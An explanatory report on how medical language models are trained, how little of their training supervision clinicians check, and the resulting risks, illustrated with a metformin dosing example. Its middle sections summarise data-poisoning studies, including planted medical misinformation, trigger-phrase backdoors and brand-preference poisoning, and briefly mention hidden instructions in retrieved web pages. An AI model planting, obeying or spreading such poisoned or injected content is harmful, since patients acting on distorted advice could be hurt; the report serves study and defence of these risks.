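# Medical language models trained on data that no expert has checked: safety and reliability risks

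## How medical language models are trained and where doctors check the data

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many people now ask these models medical questions. Researchers have trained some models further on medical material, but far more people use general chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

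Developers train a medical language model by running it on very large amounts of material and adjusting its internal numbers so that its output moves closer to what the material marks as right. Training supervision is whatever sets that target. It can be text to imitate, an example answer, the answer key of an exam, a reward, or a preference for one reply over another. Expert verification means that a qualified clinician has checked a piece of training supervision and found it medically correct. Much of the supervision used to train today's models is never checked this way. The training procedure has no separate test of medical truth, so it moves the model towards the supervision even when the supervision is wrong.

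Medical language models are trained in stages, and doctors are much more likely to see the data in some stages than in others. The following question serves as an example throughout. A 70-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day, and her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of kidney function that is normally around 90 or higher) has fallen to 38. How should her dose change? Kidney guidelines now recommend halving the maximum dose, to about 1,000 mg a day, when the eGFR is between 30 and 44. Below 30, they recommend stopping metformin because it builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing.

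### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The "right answer" is whatever the page's author wrote next. The corpora have grown fast. *Implementing Large Language Models in Health Care* (Li, Fu and Python, 2025) reports that the training material for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 included about 7,000 unpublished books, while GPT-3 in 2020 used about 45 terabytes of text. For a current model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). The text includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026 from sites that include academic repositories, government sites, and community and general-interest sites.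 OpenAI reports filtering the text for quality and safety but describes no medical check.

The metformin question shows how an error can enter the training data without anyone making a mistake. Until 2016, the US label barred metformin for women whose serum creatinine, an older and cruder marker of kidney function, was 1.4 mg/dL or more. This patient's would be about that high. The Food and Drug Administration then replaced the rule with eGFR thresholds. A crawl that reaches back to 2013 can therefore include pages where a doctor advised stopping the drug, which was correct then but is now out of date. It can also include a forum post from someone who stayed on the full dose and felt fine. The model is trained on all of these pages, and how likely it is to give a particular answer depends in part on how often that answer appears.

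Developers of specialist models sometimes add a second round of training on medical text alone. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this continued pretraining in their survey, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their examples include MedFound, trained on biomedical literature and clinical data, and EHR-R1, trained on 3.5 million patient records. These sources are better than the open web, but hospital records document what clinicians did, including their mistakes. If nobody reduced a patient's metformin when her kidneys failed, a model trained on her record learns from that error too.

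### Fine-tuning

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on example questions and answers, which turns it into an assistant. At this stage a clinician could in principle write or read every example, and sometimes does. Ren and colleagues treat data that medical experts wrote or verified as the gold standard, and give Google's Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 and AMIE as examples. They also report that expert annotation costs so much that many developers use examples generated by models instead. The most common method is distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model writes out answers with their reasoning and a smaller model learns to imitate them.

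Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) describe the training data for Aloe, a family of open medical models from Barcelona, in unusual detail. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* lists about 1.6 million medical examples. Seventeen public datasets supplied 925,000 that the team counts as real data and 225,000 that GPT-4 or ChatGPT had written. The team used Llama 3.1 70B to write 420,000 more, so language models wrote roughly two in five of the medical examples.

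About half of the new examples came from questions built on abstracts of medical research papers, and nearly all the rest came from exam questions. One exam source was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The team gave Llama a question and its correct option and asked for a step-by-step explanation ending in that option. For HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish specialisation exams, they discarded any explanation that ended in a different answer and generated new ones until the answer matched.

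This is a sensible guard against the writing model's mistakes if the answer key is right, but if the key is wrong, it favours wrong answers over correct ones. If an exam from before 2016 has "stop metformin" as its answer, the procedure produces a fluent paragraph of kidney physiology in favour of stopping and discards any draft that reached the better answer. Later cleaning would be unlikely to catch the error. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues removed duplicates and broken entries, had software score each example for complexity and quality, and dropped the lowest tenth, but a well-written argument for the wrong dose can score highly on both measures.

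### Reinforcement learning against an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that receive a higher reward. With multiple-choice questions, the reward can simply be 1 if the model's final choice matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. AlphaMed, one of the models that Ren and colleagues survey, was trained with rule-based rewards on multiple-choice clinical questions, without any worked examples of reasoning. It still developed useful medical reasoning, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The method needs only questions and answer keys, which are available from old exams.

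Clinicians usually helped produce those exams, but they approved the version given to candidates, and the training file can differ from it. The Aloe team's training data includes a version of HeadQA translated by Google's translation service. Bilingual and native speakers evaluated the translation for adequacy and fluency. They were checking the language, which is a different task from finding medical errors, such as a unit or a "not" dropped in translation.

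Several medical projects, including Lingshu, Baichuan-M2 and EHR-R1, use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, say eight, and a grader gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average) / standard deviation, where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward and the average and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of the eight answers match the answer key and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two matching answers each get an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six get about −0.6. The update makes the wording of the matching answers more probable and that of the others less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too much in one step. If all eight answers earn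 the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

No term in that calculation refers to medicine. If the key contains the outdated metformin answer and six of the eight answers correctly recommend halving the dose, the update pushes the model away from those six. Whoever writes the answer key therefore sets the goal of the training, and the algorithm does not require the writer to be a doctor or even a person.

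### Reinforcement learning with preferences and rubrics

Most real health questions don't come with answer choices, so developers need another way to score open-ended replies. One way is to collect preferences. In the original version, as Li and colleagues describe it, people rank several of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Direct preference optimization is a simpler method that trains on the ranked pairs without the second model.

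Specialists may do the ranking. MedFound's developers used expert preferences, according to Ren and colleagues. The Aloe team used about 103,000 medical comparisons ranked by GPT-4, plus some 141,000 general ones meant to reflect ordinary human taste. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers from outside platforms doing "preference selection" and mentions no medical qualification for that work. A lay reader comparing two replies about metformin can tell which is clearer and kinder, but has little reason to mark down the clearer one if it tells the patient to carry on with 2,000 mg.

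The other way is a rubric, a checklist of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. Training needs far more grades than people can give, so an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, commonly checks each answer against the rubric. A doctor who writes the rubric has real influence over what counts as a good answer, but only on the points the rubric covers. For example, if an item is "mentions that kidney function affects the dose", a reply that mentions this and then recommends the wrong dose, 1,500 mg, still gets full credit for that item.

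### What "unverified" can mean

People often call such material "unverified", a word that covers three separate conditions. One is that the data's source is unknown. For example, a web page with no author or date has no training provenance, meaning no record of where it came from, who or what labelled it and who checked it. The page may still be a faithful copy of a good textbook.

Labels can come from a machine, as Aloe's explanations do. The source of these explanations is well documented, since Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues published the datasets, the prompts and the name of the model that wrote them, but clinicians did not judge each one. Errors in machine labels also tend to follow a pattern, because a model that has learned something false about metformin is liable to repeat it in every example that mentions the drug.

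In other cases, a person without medical training labelled the data. These labels are likely to favour whatever reads well, and a complete record of who did the work doesn't correct that. More than one of these conditions can apply to the same data, and none of them means that the data is wrong. If no one has reviewed an exam key for ten years, most of its answers are probably still right.

There are too few doctors to check all the training data, though that would be the obvious remedy. At one minute per example, Aloe's 1.6 million medical examples would take one clinician about 27,000 hours, or some thirteen years of full-time work. The metformin question would take more than a minute, because the checker has to look up the current guideline, and the answer must be checked again when the guideline changes. Money can buy more web text, computing power and model-written answers, but clinicians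 take years to train and have patients to see. OpenAI (2026), announcing its products for hospitals in January, wrote that a network of more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years. Even that large effort covered well under half as many items as there are medical examples in Aloe's training set.

### What people use in late 2026, and what developers disclose

According to OpenAI's July announcement, GPT-5.5 Instant answered health questions for free ChatGPT users and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol answered them for paying users. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI also has a version for professionals, which its *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page describes as free for verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Early in the year, EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats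 up* put OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, at 45% and ChatGPT at 15.6% among the AI tools that physicians used. Anthropic sells Claude to hospitals and insurers and lets US subscribers connect their health records. Microsoft has a preview of Copilot Health, and Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a health model in development that the Mayo Clinic will own.

OpenAI has published the most about its doctors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June its network of doctors, across 26 specialties and 60 countries, had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. According to the same announcement, their feedback goes into rubrics and evaluation criteria that help researchers measure the answers. In January OpenAI had gone further and written that the feedback "directly informed model training", and in July it referred to "dedicated training"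 for health. None of these announcements gives the share of the training supervision that a physician wrote or checked. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra comes closest to the subject. It mentions "experienced professionals" who helped create data on real-world knowledge work, but not doctors.

Nearly all the physician work that OpenAI describes in detail concerns finished answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reported that physician advisers tested the tool in 6,924 conversations before its release and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. In another of the company's own tests, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. These are good results for a model whose pretraining data no doctor could have read in full, but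 the tests check only output. A clinician who approves an answer about metformin has not seen the training text, answer key or ranking that produced it.

Other developers disclose less. Anthropic's account of how it trained Fable 5.1 lists public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but does not mention clinicians. Physician-written criteria appear later in the same document, in a benchmark that Anthropic used to test the model. On its launch page for Claude for Healthcare, Anthropic promises not to train on users' health data but does not say whether doctors helped with training. Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* credits an internal clinical team and an outside panel of more than 230 physicians with "medical expertise, safety feedback, and real‑world perspective", which could mean training, testing or both. California now requires developers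 to publish a summary of their training data, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets.

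## False medical text in the pretraining corpus

A modern pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, one person would need more than 50,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. Developers filter the corpus with software that cannot tell whether medical claims are correct. Doctors could read a random sample, but it would almost certainly miss a rare false claim.

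### How false claims get past the filters

Most false medical text reaches the web in ordinary ways, such as when people make false claims to sell remedies, misremember what a doctor told them, or leave an old page up after the guidance has changed. Researchers also post preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, and some contain errors. When a journal retracts a paper, the publisher marks its own copy, but copies on other sites and later articles that relied on the findings often stay unchanged. A crawler that collects one of these gets the findings without the retraction notice.

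Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to a web page ends up in training data. They worked on stored copies from Common Crawl, so no real website changed. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% carried text from outsiders. About 72% of the team's simulated additions reached the plain text that developers extract from a page. Of that text, 5.5% passed the filters, which were rules on length and repetition, a language detector and a quality classifier. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of pages, about twice the share that Wikipedia has in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters the team used.

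The planted text survived filtering at a rate not significantly different from that of ordinary additions, which was 7.2%. The filters score whole documents, so a false sentence on a good page gets in with the rest of the page. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed planted nonsense but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims recognisable.

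Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, sorted the parts of the Pile, a popular open training corpus, by whether anyone moderates what goes in. They classed Common Crawl and user-submitted subtitles as vulnerable to tampering, and PubMed, Wikipedia and published books as stable. PubMed supplies most of the medical terms in the Pile, although Common Crawl also contributes a significant share. Stable sources are hard for outsiders to tamper with, but they can still contain outdated medicine. Project Gutenberg, which is classed as stable, holds books from before 1919, and many PubMed papers give advice that is now out of date.

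### Why a rare topic is easier to distort

Models learn facts largely through repetition. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) matched quiz questions to the pretraining documents that mentioned the same people, places and things. Models answered more accurately when more documents covered the question, and the relationship was causal as well as correlational. It held in models of up to 176 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Web text covers facts very unevenly. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia describe corpora in which most knowledge appears infrequently, and warn that common tests obscure models' failures on that knowledge. Medical terms follow the same pattern in the Pile, where Alber and colleagues found that those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure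 were the most frequent and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest.

A few false documents can make up a large share of the text on a topic that has few accurate ones. For example, 2,000 false articles about high blood pressure would be 1% of the coverage if there were 198,000 accurate ones, but the same number about an uncommon drug would be half the coverage if there were only 2,000 accurate ones.

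Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how the proportion of false statements in training data affects a model's answers. They continued pretraining four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-established facts, varying how many of the statements were false. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when 90% were. The share of answers that matched neither the true nor the false version barely changed. The models mostly moved directly from the right answer to the wrong one, so a user would see no hedging to warn them.

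In the same experiment, when every fact received equal exposure, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. Rare facts are therefore easier to distort because fewer false documents are needed to reach a given ratio of false to true documents, not because the facts are inherently more fragile. The percentages also do not predict the effect in a web-scale corpus, since the extra training contained only statements about the tested facts.

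Metformin is one of the most widely prescribed drugs in the world, and there is plenty of accurate text about it, which false claims from a few cranks are unlikely to outweigh. The old creatinine rule for prescribing metformin is a greater risk, because careful writers repeated it on many pages for years.

### An experiment with planted medical misinformation

Data poisoning means deliberately planting false material where it will enter training data. Alber and colleagues simulated it on their own copy of the Pile. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had an AI model write false articles on 30 of them, and kept the other 30 as controls. They then trained six new models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each, with the false articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. Further experiments used only vaccine misinformation, in amounts as low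 as 0.001% of tokens. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters and trained on about 105 billion tokens.

To measure harm, the team gave corrupted and clean models short openings about an aspect of a topic, such as its treatment or risks, to continue. Clinicians then read hundreds of these passages and judged which could harm a patient. At the lowest dose, about 2,000 articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's finding that this "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report, says that over 7% of answers were harmful at a dose of 0.001% and over 10% at 0.01%. It also quotes the researchers, who were surprised that at the higher doses the models wrote more harmful text about topics that nobody had targeted.

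The statistical evidence for the lowest-dose result is weak. Carew, summarising the study for doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The result is more believable because the effect increased with the dose. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. Some accounts have exaggerated what the researchers did. A page for referring doctors from NYU Langone, the hospital system where the work was done, says that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but they trained their own small models.

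The corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, including MedQA. This is probably because few exam questions cover the planted topics, and because models this small tend to score close to chance on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

A later experiment with a larger model supports the same conclusion. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model extra training on false statements about the spleen, and another copy the same training on true statements. On MMLU, a general exam of 14,042 questions, the misinformed copy scored 8.0 points below the original model. Nearly all of this drop came from the extra training itself, since the copy trained on true statements scored only 0.2 points higher than the misinformed one.

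Asking about the planted fact directly is a better test, but it can also mislead. In another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a simple program had to pick a country's capital from a board of eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers as clues. The smallest model had read false statements about 11 capitals in each of three training runs. In 15 of those 33 cases, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the program switched from the true capital to the planted one. By analogy, a model might give the right metformin dose when a tester asks for it and still produce a discharge plan influenced by the wrong one.

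Models can also repeat false claims from their training data unprompted. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that exaggerated arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were replies to prompts that did not mention arson.

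### Repairs and the knowledge-graph screen

Alber and colleagues tried three common fixes on their corrupted models. They added an instruction to follow the best evidence, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. The team cautions that its models had not been trained to follow instructions or make good use of supplied text, so the fixes might work better on a commercial assistant.

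Their own remedy checks the model's answers without changing the model. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple statements, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". An algorithm then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships that other software had extracted from PubMed, and treats the statement as suspect if it isn't there. The method flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 85.7%.

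These numbers overstate how well the screen would perform in a clinic. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that roughly seven in ten test passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If 7% of a model's answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the screen would catch about 64 of the 70 harmful answers in every thousand. It would also flag around 520 harmless ones, so many that hospital staff would soon learn to ignore it.

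The graph is also of limited use in the running example, because it can record that metformin may treat type 2 diabetes, but that is equally true at 1,000 mg and at 2,000 mg.

### Does the number of planted documents matter, or their share?

Alber and colleagues measured the size of an attack as a share of the training data. Kowatek's page quotes them as saying that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. By that reasoning, a larger corpus gives some protection because an attacker has to plant more articles.

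Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly the same as models and their training corpora grow. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using between 6 and 260 billion tokens in the main runs. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens, about a sixth of the lowest proportion Alber and colleagues tested.

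The experiment did not test whether 250 web pages could corrupt a frontier model's medical advice. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would be about 0.000004% of the text, nearly 40 times more dilute than anything in the main experiment. The team also did not check whether the behaviour survives the fine-tuning and safety training that commercial models go through. In a smaller test, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

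The planted behaviour was also a special case. Its trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so no clean document showed the model what else should follow it, whereas a false statement about metformin competes with every accurate page on the drug. This probably explains why the number of planted documents decided the outcome for Souly and colleagues, while the ratio of false to true statements mattered so much for Churina and colleagues. False statements about a little-known drug compete with fewer accurate pages, and those about an invented disease with almost none.

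Graf and colleagues offer some evidence that later training weakens the effect of planted text. They planted preferences between rival brands, including the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With planted text at 0.001% of tokens, the largest model favoured the promoted brand 11 percentage points more often than a clean model did. At 0.1%, the gap was 19 points. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations, both gaps shrank to between 2 and 3 points. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The trend is encouraging, but these models are far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on the survival of such effects as inconclusive.

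The share of bad text affects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This damage, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the damage changed smoothly with ε, theory would give *a* = 2, and cutting the bad text to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The researchers' explanation, that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, gives exponents below 2, so cleaning a corpus would reduce the damage more slowly than the smooth theory predicts. With *a* = 1, for instance, cutting the bad text to a tenth would cut the damage only to a tenth.

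### Bixonimania, and the difference between training and retrieval

A false web page can reach a patient without entering any training data, because many chatbots use retrieval, which means they look up documents when answering and base their replies on them. If a site takes down a false page, later searches stop finding it, but a model that learned the claim in pretraining keeps it until further training changes it. Both routes can produce the same sentence, so it is hard to tell which one was responsible in a real case.

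The best-known case is bixonimania, an eye condition that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show students how information travels from the web into chatbots. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team put out two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024 that attributed sore eyes and discoloured eyelids to screens. They made the hoax easy to spot. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

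By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that chatbots suggested it only after going through conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations. Later, a peer-reviewed journal article cited the fake research and described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

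Osmanovic Thunström presents the episode mainly as a lesson about training data. She explains that most language models are trained on data from Common Crawl, and says she had expected a filter to stop the preprints. Training data is hard to accept as the explanation for the first replies, because the chatbots picked up bixonimania within weeks and a page normally takes months to get from a crawl into a finished model. Even in 2026, about four months passed between the end of OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra and the model's release.

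Retrieval easily explains that speed. Microsoft built Copilot on its Bing search engine, and a search for an invented word can return only the pages that use it. A search for eyelid discolouration and blue light could have led to the same preprints. Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. Neither article describes the obvious check of asking the same models with web search switched off.

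Later replies are more ambiguous. By 2025, developers had released models whose crawls could have included the posts, so a chatbot that brought up bixonimania then might have learned about it from its training data, looked it up, or both. Repeating the test today would not show which, because bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and press coverage explaining the hoax. The episode is good evidence that chatbots repeat medical claims from unreliable sources, but it is much weaker evidence about pretraining than people often assume.

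The journal article matters more for training. It moved the claim from preprints into the peer-reviewed literature, which developers of medical models seek out because they expect it to be reliable. A crawler that collected the article would pick up a serious description of a skin condition, with no mention of the Starship Enterprise to show that it was a joke.

### Chatbots and stem-cell clinics

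A study from November 2026 should be read with the same care. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links from the answers. Research institutions supplied about half of the links, businesses selling treatments to consumers 23.4%, and government and other public institutions 3.7%.

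Links to for-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. The researchers found that 17.3% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that none of the questions had mentioned. They believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in search results.

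These findings concern the sources that chatbots display, so they bear on retrieval more than on training. Results varied widely between products, which suggests that companies can substantially reduce the problem through their choice of search engine and ranking. Counting links also doesn't show whether an answer was wrong, since a chatbot could cite a clinic's page while warning that the treatment is unproven. Crawlers can also collect the clinics' pages from the open web for training, but the study did not measure whether any model had learned from them.

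For tools already in use, retrieval may be the more urgent worry. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that a web page or clinical note can contain hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour when it reads them, and describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data. But retrieval is also one of the better remedies for sparse training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that looking up documents made models less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in pretraining. For the metformin patient, a search that finds the current kidney guideline can override thousands of outdated pages. For someone with a rare disease, it may find little besides a clinic's sales page. A hospital can quickly block that clinic's website from its search tool, but it has no comparable way to remove a claim the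 model has already learned.

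## Fine-tuning on example answers that no doctor has reviewed

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so people can check much more of it. The Aloe models learned from about 1.8 billion tokens of example questions and answers, while modern pretraining corpora contain trillions. Even so, many developers train on answers that no clinician has checked, which can affect a model in more ways than making it repeat individual wrong answers.

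### Where the example answers come from

Some example answers come from online consultations, where a doctor types a reply to a patient's question, usually without examining the patient or having a colleague check the answer. If the woman on metformin never mentioned her eGFR, a doctor might reasonably have told her to continue the usual dose. A model trained on that exchange learns the advice, and nothing in the text shows that a test result was missing.

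According to Ren and colleagues, the developers of the Meerkat model generated step-by-step reasoning directly from medical textbooks to reduce invented claims. A textbook is a better basis for example answers than what another model generates without a source, but turning it into reasoning steps can still introduce errors, and textbooks go out of date.

Answers written by a stronger model are more common. Some developers have the answers checked, but often by another model. Ren and colleagues cite HuatuoGPT-o1 and ClinicalGPT-R1, whose developers used teacher models to validate the reasoning. A teacher model that learned the old creatinine rule for metformin may well approve an answer that repeats it.

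Conversations with users can also become training data. In July 2026, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that drew on a user's connected medical records, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, no longer includes that promise. OpenAI may now use these conversations to improve its models when the user's model improvement setting is on, but it still does not train foundation models on the synced records themselves.

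The notice does not explain how a conversation would become training supervision. A chat log shows what the patient asked and what ChatGPT replied, but it rarely shows whether the advice was right. If the patient thanks ChatGPT for telling her to stay on 2,000 mg, the conversation looks like a success even if the advice was wrong.

### Where people looked at Aloe's data

A team can put a lot of human work into a dataset without any doctor judging the answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked each of Aloe's source datasets for formatting faults and listed irrelevant questions and answers to remove. They also wrote 110 templates for phrasing the tasks, along with the prompts that told Llama how to write its explanations. They call some of the source datasets "expert-reviewed", but they describe no clinical check of the 420,000 answers that Llama wrote.

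Llama had more source material for some datasets than for others. For about 183,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exams, it had the correct option and a short explanation from the dataset. For PubMedQA, it had a research abstract and an answer taken from the abstract's conclusion. One study's conclusion is not a clinical recommendation, yet a small study that found full-dose metformin harmless at an eGFR of 38 could become an example answer. For PolyMed, a collection of diagnostic cases, Llama wrote both the questions and the answers.

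Doctors judged the models' answers only after training had finished, so their judgments could not have corrected any training example. The team recruited 49 physicians through the mailing list of a Spanish medical college and showed them pairs of answers to health questions from Reddit. The answers came from the two largest Aloe models and from the general Llama and Qwen models of the same size. The physicians made 695 choices, and no model beat another by a statistically significant margin. With about 116 choices for each of the six pairings, a model would have had to win roughly 60% of them to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

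### New facts can damage old ones

Example answers can do harm even when they are correct. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and simple questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts.

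The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. By then, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the original model had reliably got right, compared with 98.4% for a model trained equally long on well-known facts.

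Gekhman and colleagues summed up the relationship in a linear formula, with accuracy in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

For a dataset of half known and half unknown examples, the formula gives about 40.5% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. The figure falls to 36.4% once the model has learned both halves. It also fell for kinds of question that were not in the training data, but by less than half as much.

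All the new facts in this experiment came from a reference database, so having an expert approve every example would not have prevented the damage. The most useful examples were those the model already got right some of the time. A reviewer cannot identify these from the examples alone, because they depend on the model.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer open models, with 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on well-known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%.

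The new facts seem to cause damage by overwriting older ones that the model stores in a similar way. To look for the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about places and varied only the names. Names that resembled real ones caused damage that grew quickly with the number of facts, while random codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. For instance, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. These results do not fit the popular theory that training a model on confident answers it has no basis for teaches it to answer confidently whether or not it has one. If that were the cause, the damage should be the same whatever the new facts are about.

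Many names in medicine are similar. Sitagliptin, saxagliptin and linagliptin are all diabetes drugs, but doctors reduce the dose of only the first two when the kidneys are failing. Neither team tested facts about drugs, but Kaplan and colleagues would expect names this similar to make learning one fact damage a model's knowledge of another.

The bluffing theory still has some support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those replies all gave an exact dose, the model would probably give one too. A model could therefore lose facts through overwriting and then fail to admit to the gaps because it is imitating its training replies.

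Kaplan and colleagues reduced this forgetting with self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, then penalized the model whenever its predictions drifted from the copy's. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. The penalty applies whether or not the old predictions were right, so it would also tend to preserve an outdated metformin rule.

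### Answers sound clinical before they are right

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model picked up the format of the answers within one or two passes through the data, before it had learned many of the new facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reports a similar finding from 2023, that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the style of its examples. It also cites a common argument that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining.

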